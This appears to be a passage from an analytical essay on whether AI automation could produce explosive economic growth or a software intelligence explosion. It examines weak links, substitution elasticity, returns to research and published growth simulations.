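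The effects would reach most of the economy late. If AI did 5% of production tasks, a tenfold rise in AI labour would directly raise output by only about 7%. For this direct effect alone to raise growth from 3% to 30%, AI labour would have to increase more than two thousandfold in a single year. Investment and better technology would add to the effect over time, but in a world like the simulated one, AI progress could be extremely fast for several years before growth in world output came close to 30%. The delay would be shorter if AI took over more of production in the meantime.

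An economy could also reach 30% growth without crossing the threshold. If AI does a share f of the tasks everywhere, and the human workforce keeps growing at a steady rate, the model's values imply that long-run growth is (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times its rate without AI. Growth is about 1.4 times as fast at 4% automation and slightly more than twice as fast at 8%, which roughly matches the paper's finding that 8% is enough to double growth. At just over 12%, growth is ten times as fast, which would turn 3% growth into steady 30% growth.

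The exact position of the threshold matters less than it seems, since an economy slightly below it and one slightly above it would look alike for a long time. Long-run growth rises from twice its normal rate at 8% automation to nine times at 12%, so a small error in any of the values could turn a forecast of moderate growth into one of explosive growth, or the reverse.

### Whether unlimited researchers can be put to work

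The timing also depends on the model's assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Under this assumption, a large enough team can make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

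Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, adds to the standard model the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are one example. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

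It is hard to tell from past data which case applies. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to coordinate them, so the limit would seldom have affected the data. Trammell still expects that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for its timing incomplete. AI researchers might coordinate better than human teams, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know. That would raise the limit a great deal when research is automated, but progress could still reach it later.

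Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how long each round of improvement takes. A new training method can take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. However large the gain from each round, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds shrink toward zero length, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate for a while, continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

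This is a good objection to a singularity but a weaker one to explosive growth. Output that grows by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, which leaves time for many rounds of software improvement even if each takes several months. Chip development is slower, and if each round took at least a few years, the effect of hardware would be much weaker than the original values imply.

### Odds for each loop

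Davidson had earlier estimated probabilities for the loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper with Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill for Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. Assuming AI can do all the relevant work, they gave a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. They gave 65% for chip technology (better chip designs and manufacturing methods) and 80% for chip production (AI and robots building more chip factories).

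These figures are judgements based on rough evidence about the returns in each loop, not the results of a model. For software, r is estimated at about 1, which is the threshold, so the odds are even if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Chip production gets the highest figure, although it depends least on new ideas. Doubling the factories, machines and AI workforce should roughly double chip output, so even modest improvements in technology would make growth accelerate.

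Forethought's 65% for chip technology is surprisingly low compared with what the 2026 model implies. If the returns to hardware research were really 5, they could fall by almost 80% and full automation would still produce acceleration, so the probability ought to be well above 65%. Accepting the Forethought figure therefore means doubting that past returns will last and treating the 13% threshold as optimistic. The columns for a lower hardware value and for halved returns are then at least as reasonable a guide as the original column.

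The software loop would most likely start first, because software can improve in months on existing chips, while better chips need new production lines and more chips need new factories. But the software loop has the lowest odds of the three, and the loop with the highest odds needs the most construction. Multiplying or adding the three probabilities would be a mistake because they overlap: a surprise about how hard research is would affect at least two of them.

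### Why hard research matters more here

The difficulty of research does little to prevent growth that comes from multiplying AI workers. In the condition above, full automation of production contributes 1 by itself, whatever the returns to research are.

The case that starts with automated research depends heavily on the returns to research. In the six-year simulation, research contributes 1.28 to the sum of 1.33, and production contributes 0.05. If the returns in every field were half the original values, the sum would fall to about 0.69, below the threshold for accelerating growth. An economy with fully automated production would stay at or above the threshold under the same change.

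Lower returns would not necessarily rule out explosive growth, even on the view that it begins with research. If all returns were halved and software research were fully automated, growth would still accelerate once AI did about 13% of the tasks in the other sectors, compared with 5% in the simulation. If the hardware value were also 0.5, AI would have to do about 28%. If research turns out to be harder, AI has to take over more ordinary work before growth accelerates, which brings this view closer to the one that relies on multiplying AI workers.

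## The view that tasks AI cannot speed up will keep growth moderate

Many growth economists reject the assumption behind the 13% threshold, that abundant AI labour can make up for slow human tasks. They expect the tasks that AI can't speed up to limit the whole economy, much as one slow machine limits a production line.

Charles Jones, who published the equation for ideas in 1995, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year despite this increase in computing power. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

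In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls slow tasks like this "weak links" and concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

### What σ measures

Suppose a bakery spends an hour baking each batch of bread and then an hour delivering it. If baking becomes instant, the bakery can at most double its output, because each delivery still takes an hour. If the bakers then join the delivery staff and double its size, each delivery takes half an hour and output rises to four times its original level. A research team that spends half its time designing experiments and half checking results would face the same limits if AI did all the designing.

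In both examples the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half. If σ were close to zero, the bakery would need baking and delivery in fixed proportions, and instant baking would not raise output until some bakers moved to delivery. If σ were 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas assumption behind the 13% threshold, unlimited baking would allow unlimited output even with the same delivery vans.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presents a growth model in which the least productive tasks hold back total output. As machines take over tasks, the products of those tasks become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to products that are still slow and expensive to make, which economists call the Baumol effect. Growth can therefore stay modest even when machines do nearly all tasks.

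The same paper shows that output can become infinite in finite time if machines fully automate both production and research. It also gives an example in which automating only part of the work is enough, because σ is 1 and there are no weak links. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that the original proof for that example contained an error. The result still holds because Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later found a shorter one.

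### Seventy years of automation

The 2019 model showed that weak links could restrain growth, but not by how much. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the size of this effect. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving much faster than people do.

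Jones and Tonetti use official productivity data for US private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries, including computers and retail, from 1987 to 2017. There are no official data on which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

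In private business, machines' productivity on a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, it grew at least 9.5 points faster. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Automation has therefore driven most past growth, yet growth has stayed steady.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of the AI tool a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The task lists also leave out work that didn't exist at the start of the period.

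### Simulated growth to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with σ at 0.3. In their model, higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research.

If machines keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950, US growth would rise only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people would make no visible difference for the next 75 years.

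In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, if machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, exceeds 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

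In a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones presented newer simulations. The slow case hardly changed, but growth in the fast case reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income per person rises from about three times its old trend in 2040 to more than 23 times in 2050. This implies average growth of about 25% a year over that decade, and since growth keeps accelerating, it must pass 30% before 2050.

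The best-known weak-link model can therefore produce explosive growth by mid-century, at least for the United States. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that the newer version sets σ at 0.2. A lower σ tightens bottlenecks, so the faster growth must come from other changes to the model.

The dates in the fast case should not be taken literally. The simulation starts around 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual US rate, so the real economy is already well behind the simulated schedule.

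Jones and Tonetti also derive a rough test of whether growth eventually explodes:

(0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The full model gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rough test gives 1.3 for private business, which is above the threshold.

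So the model does not show that past patterns of automation rule out an eventual explosion. It shows more firmly that weak links make acceleration slow, and Jones himself concludes that growth could explode "but slowly". Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists is about timing, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their disagreement largely to weak links.

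### The gain from partial automation

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model for their example of a hundredfold rise in output. They start from this equation:

Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is productivity and I_i is the amount of input, such as labour, that goes into task i. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. The gain from making all but a share f of the tasks nearly free follows in four steps:

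1. At first every task gets the same input, I, so output is A × I.
2. AI makes the input to the automated tasks practically unlimited. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum.
3. The inputs that used to do those tasks move to the others, each of which now gets I/f.
4. Output becomes A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

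Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which equals (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If people keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 1/2, output rises by a factor of 10^2, or 100. If they keep 25% and σ is 1/3, it rises by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8.

Growth would average at least 30% a year only if the 100-fold gain arrived within about 17.6 years, or the 8-fold gain within about 7.9 years. If the 100-fold gain took 50 years, growth would average less than 10% a year.

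The third step matters a great deal. The table shows the gain if workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks and the gain if they don't. It also shows the longest period over which each gain would still average 30% a year.

| Tasks left to people | σ | Gain if inputs move | Longest time | Gain if they don't | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100-fold | 17.6 years | 10-fold | 8.8 years |
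| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 13.2 years | 3.2-fold | 4.4 years |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16-fold | 10.6 years | 4-fold | 5.3 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 7.9 years | 2-fold | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 1/5 | 5.7-fold | 6.6 years | 1.4-fold | 1.3 years |

Jones and Tonetti's most striking examples leave out this movement. They calculate that unlimited output from software, which makes up 2% of the US economy, would raise total output by about 2% if σ is 1/2, and by less if σ is 0.3. Unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise total output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3.

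If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the first year or two, and the larger one to the following decade. The longer simulations let workers move to the remaining tasks.

Output per worker could still rise a lot even if some weak links were permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, people still do 19% of the tasks. If that fell to 3% and the machines became almost infinitely productive, their equations imply that output per worker would rise about 18-fold before levelling off. Growth would average more than 30% a year if that rise took less than about 11 years.

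Limited AI labour would shrink these gains. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. They also see no obvious reason why the share left to people should be below 25%, though they rely on this argument less than on their others.

### How fast automation would have to be

In the extended model by Davidson and colleagues, automation can overcome bottlenecks if it is fast enough, and the formula above gives a rough minimum speed. However abundant AI labour becomes, output can't exceed a ceiling proportional to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). This ceiling rises by about 1/(1−σ) per cent when f shrinks by 1 per cent.

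If σ is 0.3 and people's share of tasks shrinks by 1.7% a year, Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for private business since 1950, the ceiling rises by about 2.4% a year. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, that share would have to shrink by about 17% a year, roughly ten times the private business rate and four times the rate in the computer industry. The required rate is about 12% a year if σ is 0.5 and 19% if it is 0.2. Better human performance or a larger workforce would reduce these required rates slightly.

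If AI and robots took over 17% of the remaining work each year, after ten years they would have taken over about 84% of the work people do now. For growth to keep accelerating beyond 30%, automation would have to speed up further.

A pace like this is plausible within AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the matching condition for research tasks, which is that the human-only share must shrink faster than (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort. The paper estimates the speed of this decline using tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days.

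The paper then estimates how much research work consists of longer tasks. Based on the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's tasks, it estimates that each doubling would automate about 60% of the work people still do. It counts only the 46% of progress it credits to better software, since more computing power would be unavailable in a purely software-driven explosion. On these figures, the share of work that only humans can do shrinks 3.45 times as fast as the condition requires, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

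This estimate uses a σ of 0.61. If σ were zero, meaning research tasks could not replace one another at all, the ratio would still be about 1.35. Weak links inside AI research are therefore unlikely to stop acceleration if METR's tasks resemble real research. But test tasks with known completion times may leave out the work that is hardest to automate, such as choosing which questions to pursue. Even if the condition is met, an explosion also requires AI labour to become cheaper fast enough to make use of the higher ceiling.

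The required speed is much harder to defend for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful 2005 trial held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

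Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that AI now learns skills that carry over between tasks, whereas the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023. This is a fair objection to extending the old trend, but it is weaker support for the 2030 date, which assumes that the rapid progress METR measures on computer tasks will carry over to physical work.

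The speed of automation may also depend on growth itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data and data allow more automation. Even when machines eventually take over every task, automation slows in the long run, and people keep a dwindling share of tasks for a very long time. But when the model includes reinvestment in capital, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate, so the long persistence of human tasks does not by itself rule out explosive growth.

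### What is known about σ

Few studies directly measure σ between tasks. Most estimates are of σ between capital and labour, which measures how far firms switch between machines and workers when their relative cost changes. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies, a range of 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from Knoblach and colleagues.

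If people keep a quarter of the tasks, the largest possible gain is about 7-fold with σ at 0.3 and more than 40,000-fold with σ at 0.87. At the higher value, weak links would hardly limit growth, and shortages of chips, energy or land would limit it much sooner.

Jones and Tonetti argue that all these figures are too high for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks they have already automated and also automate new tasks. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, while σ in the model covers only the first. This is a good reason to prefer values below 0.5, and it counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's use of the unadjusted capital-labour range.

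Computers provide some separate evidence. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. The pattern fits a σ below 1 but does not give its exact value.

σ could be higher or lower for research than for production. A laboratory can sometimes avoid a slow step, for example by working on a question that needs calculations instead of experiments, which would make σ higher. But some results are worthless until somebody has checked them, which would make σ lower. The capital-labour estimates come from fairly small changes in relative costs, whereas automated research could make some tasks thousands of times cheaper. The value of 0.61 used for AI research comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. Estimates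 of σ between computing power and research labour measure a different trade-off, and they range from no substitution to easy substitution.

Experiments inside laboratories could measure σ more directly. Suppose AI makes half of a team's work ten times faster and nobody changes jobs. The team's total output should rise by about 80% if σ is 1/2, and more than triple if σ is 1. The experiment would have to follow whole projects to completion, because the speedup on the assisted tasks would be the same in both cases.

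For the economy as a whole, the most useful evidence would be a regular survey of which tasks people still do, based on observing workplaces rather than on an AI tool's estimates. After five years, people would still be doing about 92% of their present tasks at the historical rate of automation, compared with about 40% at the rate needed for explosive growth if σ is 0.3.

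## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than automated researchers multiply

Even if AI could do every task in AI research, leaving no weak links, progress would accelerate only if the supply of automated researchers grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, and the third takes four and a half months. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter, so the number of systems reaches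 infinity eight months after the start.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, r is about 0.6, and if it takes one and a half times as many, r is about 1.7.

If r is below 1, lasting acceleration is ruled out, but progress in the first year could still be very fast. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems now improve from software, chips and spending combined.

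### Estimating r from past growth

Fully automated research doesn't exist yet, so all estimates of r come from research done mainly by people. When progress is steady, the equation for ideas implies that software grows r times as fast as research effort, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

If software doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. The arithmetic is easy, but measuring the two growth rates is hard.

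Chess programs offer some of the best data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, tracks the chess program Stockfish by its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The paper counts a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because Stockfish gains roughly that much from running twice as fast. It measures research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes. From 255 measurements of progress, it estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that r exceeds 1 for chess is about 13%.

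AI research has no comparable record. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each of three fields, which they compared with the growing number of papers published in that field.

The table compares their results with estimates for other fields. The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the others are 90% intervals. The economy-wide figure is Bloom and colleagues' estimate from earlier sections. Eth and Davidson report the estimates for chips, logic-problem solvers and linear programming.

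| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32 | |
| Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | at least 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Software for solving logic problems | 3.5 | |
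| AI chips | about 5 | |

The economy-wide figure matters for the growth of world output, but it is a poor guide to AI software, which has improved far faster. The value for chips isn't directly comparable either, because it measures effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases, as would happen in a software-driven explosion.

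The central estimates for all three fields of AI are above 1, although two of the ranges extend below it. Language models, the most relevant field, have the highest estimate. Eth and Davidson relied on an earlier analysis of computer vision by Epoch AI, which gave 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that this analysis missed, their best guess was 1 to 4. They halved that range, to 0.5 to 2, for a world where the stock of chips stops growing.

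### From an interval to a probability

Assuming that r follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, we can use a 90% interval to estimate a rough probability that r exceeds 1. For computer vision, the interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and the logarithms of these endpoints are about −0.32 and 0.74. Their midpoint is 0.21, and because a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.32. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is 0.65 standard deviations below the midpoint, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 74%.

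The same steps give about 51% for reinforcement learning and 97% for language models. These illustrative figures don't account for error in the model, and they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. For reinforcement learning, the midpoint of the interval corresponds to an r of 1.01, but the published central estimate is at least 1.2. Centring the distribution on 1.2 would raise the probability to about 62%.

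Errors in the method matter more than the shape of the curve. If we are 90% confident that the method is accurate to within a factor of two in either direction, the probability falls from 97% to 87% for language models and from 74% to 65% for computer vision. If the method instead makes every estimate 50% too high, the probability falls to 74% for language models, 27% for computer vision and 26% for reinforcement learning. Combining the estimates from the three fields wouldn't correct such an error, because Ho and Whitfill used the same method for all of them.

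### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate how long full automation would take to make software progress ten times as fast as it is now. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
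2. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software has doubled the efficiency of AI training.
4. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The weak point is the λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers would have to help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, and economists usually assume the opposite. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data can't determine λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. When progress is steady, any pair of values with the same ratio fits equally well.

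The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly it does. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 0.5, β is 0.36 and the difference is 0.14. Each doubling then takes 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes 24 doublings, or about 44 months. With the same r and λ at 1, it takes about 23 months.

If λ is lower, software also has to improve much further. Nine doublings are about a 500-fold improvement, while 24 are about 17-million-fold. r is more likely to fall below 1 over 24 doublings than over nine, because software gets closer to its physical limits.

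The calculation also leaves out any initial jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. A workforce that large could speed up research immediately, before any feedback from better software. The true figure could therefore be below 17 months, or above it if chips for experiments are scarce.

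### Errors in measuring effort and progress

The most serious bias makes r look too high. AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power while improving their software, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but much smaller ones at small scale. Researchers may also have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of chips let them work at an unexplored scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose that source of easy improvements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines a separate limit, the number of experiments those chips can run.

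Ho and Whitfill also provide figures for a second estimate that counts computing power as a research input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew by about 1.3 a year in logarithmic terms and its staff by 0.85. If computing is weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, total research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r is about 0.96, half the estimate based on published papers. Counting only staff would give an r of 1.3. Whether r is above the threshold therefore depends on the weight given to computing.

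Papers are also a poor measure of effort because a count of language papers misses some of the research behind language models, such as the work in computer vision that inspired their residual connections. A broader count would include a lot of work that never helped language models. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which has the same problem. The company figures leave out universities, whose staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

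Measures of progress mostly cover a model's initial training and miss later improvements, such as further training on particular skills or giving the model tools. Eth and Davidson think that including these improvements could as much as double r.

Ho and Whitfill also assume that software progress has been steady, which looks doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models trained to reason step by step. If effort kept growing at the same pace, faster progress would mean a higher r. But the index also reflects spending on computing, so we can't credit the whole speed-up to software.

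Together, these errors make the language-model estimate less convincing than its interval suggests. Including the missing improvements could raise the estimate, but crediting computing power for its share of the progress is enough to bring it slightly below 1.

### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as better software. The equation for ideas suits gains in running efficiency better than gains in intelligence, but existing estimates mostly use training efficiency. A gain in training efficiency lets a laboratory train a more capable model but doesn't automatically let it run more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers such a gain equals.

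Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, roughly estimates how many doublings of the number of copies are equivalent to one doubling of the effective computation used to train a model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, which doubles their estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill argue that r could instead be lower if the goal is greater intelligence, because progress toward that goal has plausibly been much slower than the growth of training efficiency.

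*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the conversion by giving each kind of progress its own r. The paper's central estimate of r is well above 1 for capability, as the previous section explained, but only 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

The efficiency estimate pools four measurements of how fast AI software has become more efficient. The table shows the value of r that each would imply by itself, calculated by dividing it by the growth of research staff, about 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms.

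| What the measurement covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed level of performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on larger scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from an experiment that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiment accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed only about 2.6. An r of 0.10 is probably too pessimistic, because laboratories in a software-driven explosion would be working at today's large scale, where such changes do pay off. Still, the experiment shows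 how much of the apparent progress in software may have depended on increasing computing power.

The row for running models is the most relevant to the number of automated researchers, but it uses data on only a few publicly available models over about 19 months. Epoch AI's estimate that AI prices fall 13-fold a year would imply an r of about 3 if better software caused the whole fall. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins caused part of it, so 3 is too high.

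In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, the returns to efficiency exceed 1 in 56% of cases, the returns to capability in 85%, and both in 49%. According to the paper, 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It assumes that people always keep some research tasks, and it counts AI that is better than any human at a task only as an efficiency gain. It could therefore underestimate an explosion led by AI with exceptional judgement about what to research.

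### Simulating an explosion

Davidson and Houlden go beyond whether progress would accelerate and estimate how much of it an explosion would compress into a year. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Median |
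|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Further efficiency gains before software reaches its limits | 10^6- to 10^16-fold | 10^11-fold |
| Times that progress doubles in speed when AI labour doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last input combines a λ of 0.6 with the assumption that labour contributes half of research input and computing the other half.

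Davidson and Houlden base their median estimate of r on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 to account for gains in capability and raise it to 4 for improvements made after initial training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by the time research is automated.

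Several of these steps are little more than informed guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on them. Without the doubling for capability, the median would be 0.6.

Their probability of about 60% that progress initially accelerates follows directly from the range they assume for r. They treat equal percentage changes in r as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability between 0.4 and 3.6 above 1. Halving both ends of the range, which lowers the median from 1.2 to 0.6, would reduce the probability of acceleration to 27%.

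The limit on software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research would need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while learning. They guess that better data and learning methods could eventually make training 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than the brain's learning. The largest measured gains in training efficiency at a fixed level of performance are only about 100-fold.

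The results are as follows:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of achieving it within a year | Chance of achieving it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here includes recent gains from both software and computing, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of it to software. Matching three years of total progress with software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software gains at the recent rate.

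The one-year results depend mainly on the assumed immediate speed-up. If software progress jumped to a faster pace at the start and then stayed there, it would reach three years of progress within one year in about 60% of cases and ten years of progress in about 17%, almost the same as in the full simulation. Further acceleration matters more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

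The model probably overstates the explosion in one respect, because less capable AI systems would have found many of the easier improvements before full automation. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual approach to full automation and reached broadly the same conclusions. They advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

The evidence supports roughly even odds that r would exceed 1 with a fixed stock of chips. The 49% and 60% figures fit that judgement, but their agreement adds little confidence because both rely partly on the same computer vision data and on similar assumptions about language models.

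### An experiment to narrow the range

Because past data can't separate λ from β, Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as randomly assigning different computing budgets to researchers. Teams of AI agents could make r easier to test directly, since an experimenter can set the exact number of agents and give every team the same starting software, chips and time.

To measure λ, the experimenter would vary the number of agents and compare how fast each team reduced the computation needed to reach a fixed score. If ten times as many agents made progress about three times as fast, λ would be 0.5. To measure β, the experimenter would keep the team size fixed and time each doubling of efficiency. If each doubling took 1.3 times as long as the last, β would be about 0.38 and r about 1.3. If each took 1.6 times as long, β would be about 0.68 and r about 0.7.

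The agents would need a problem whose solutions weren't already in their training data, or they would seem to discover ideas they had only remembered. The experimenter should also measure the cost of running the improved models, since that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Results from small models might not carry over to the largest ones, and only a few companies have enough chips to check.

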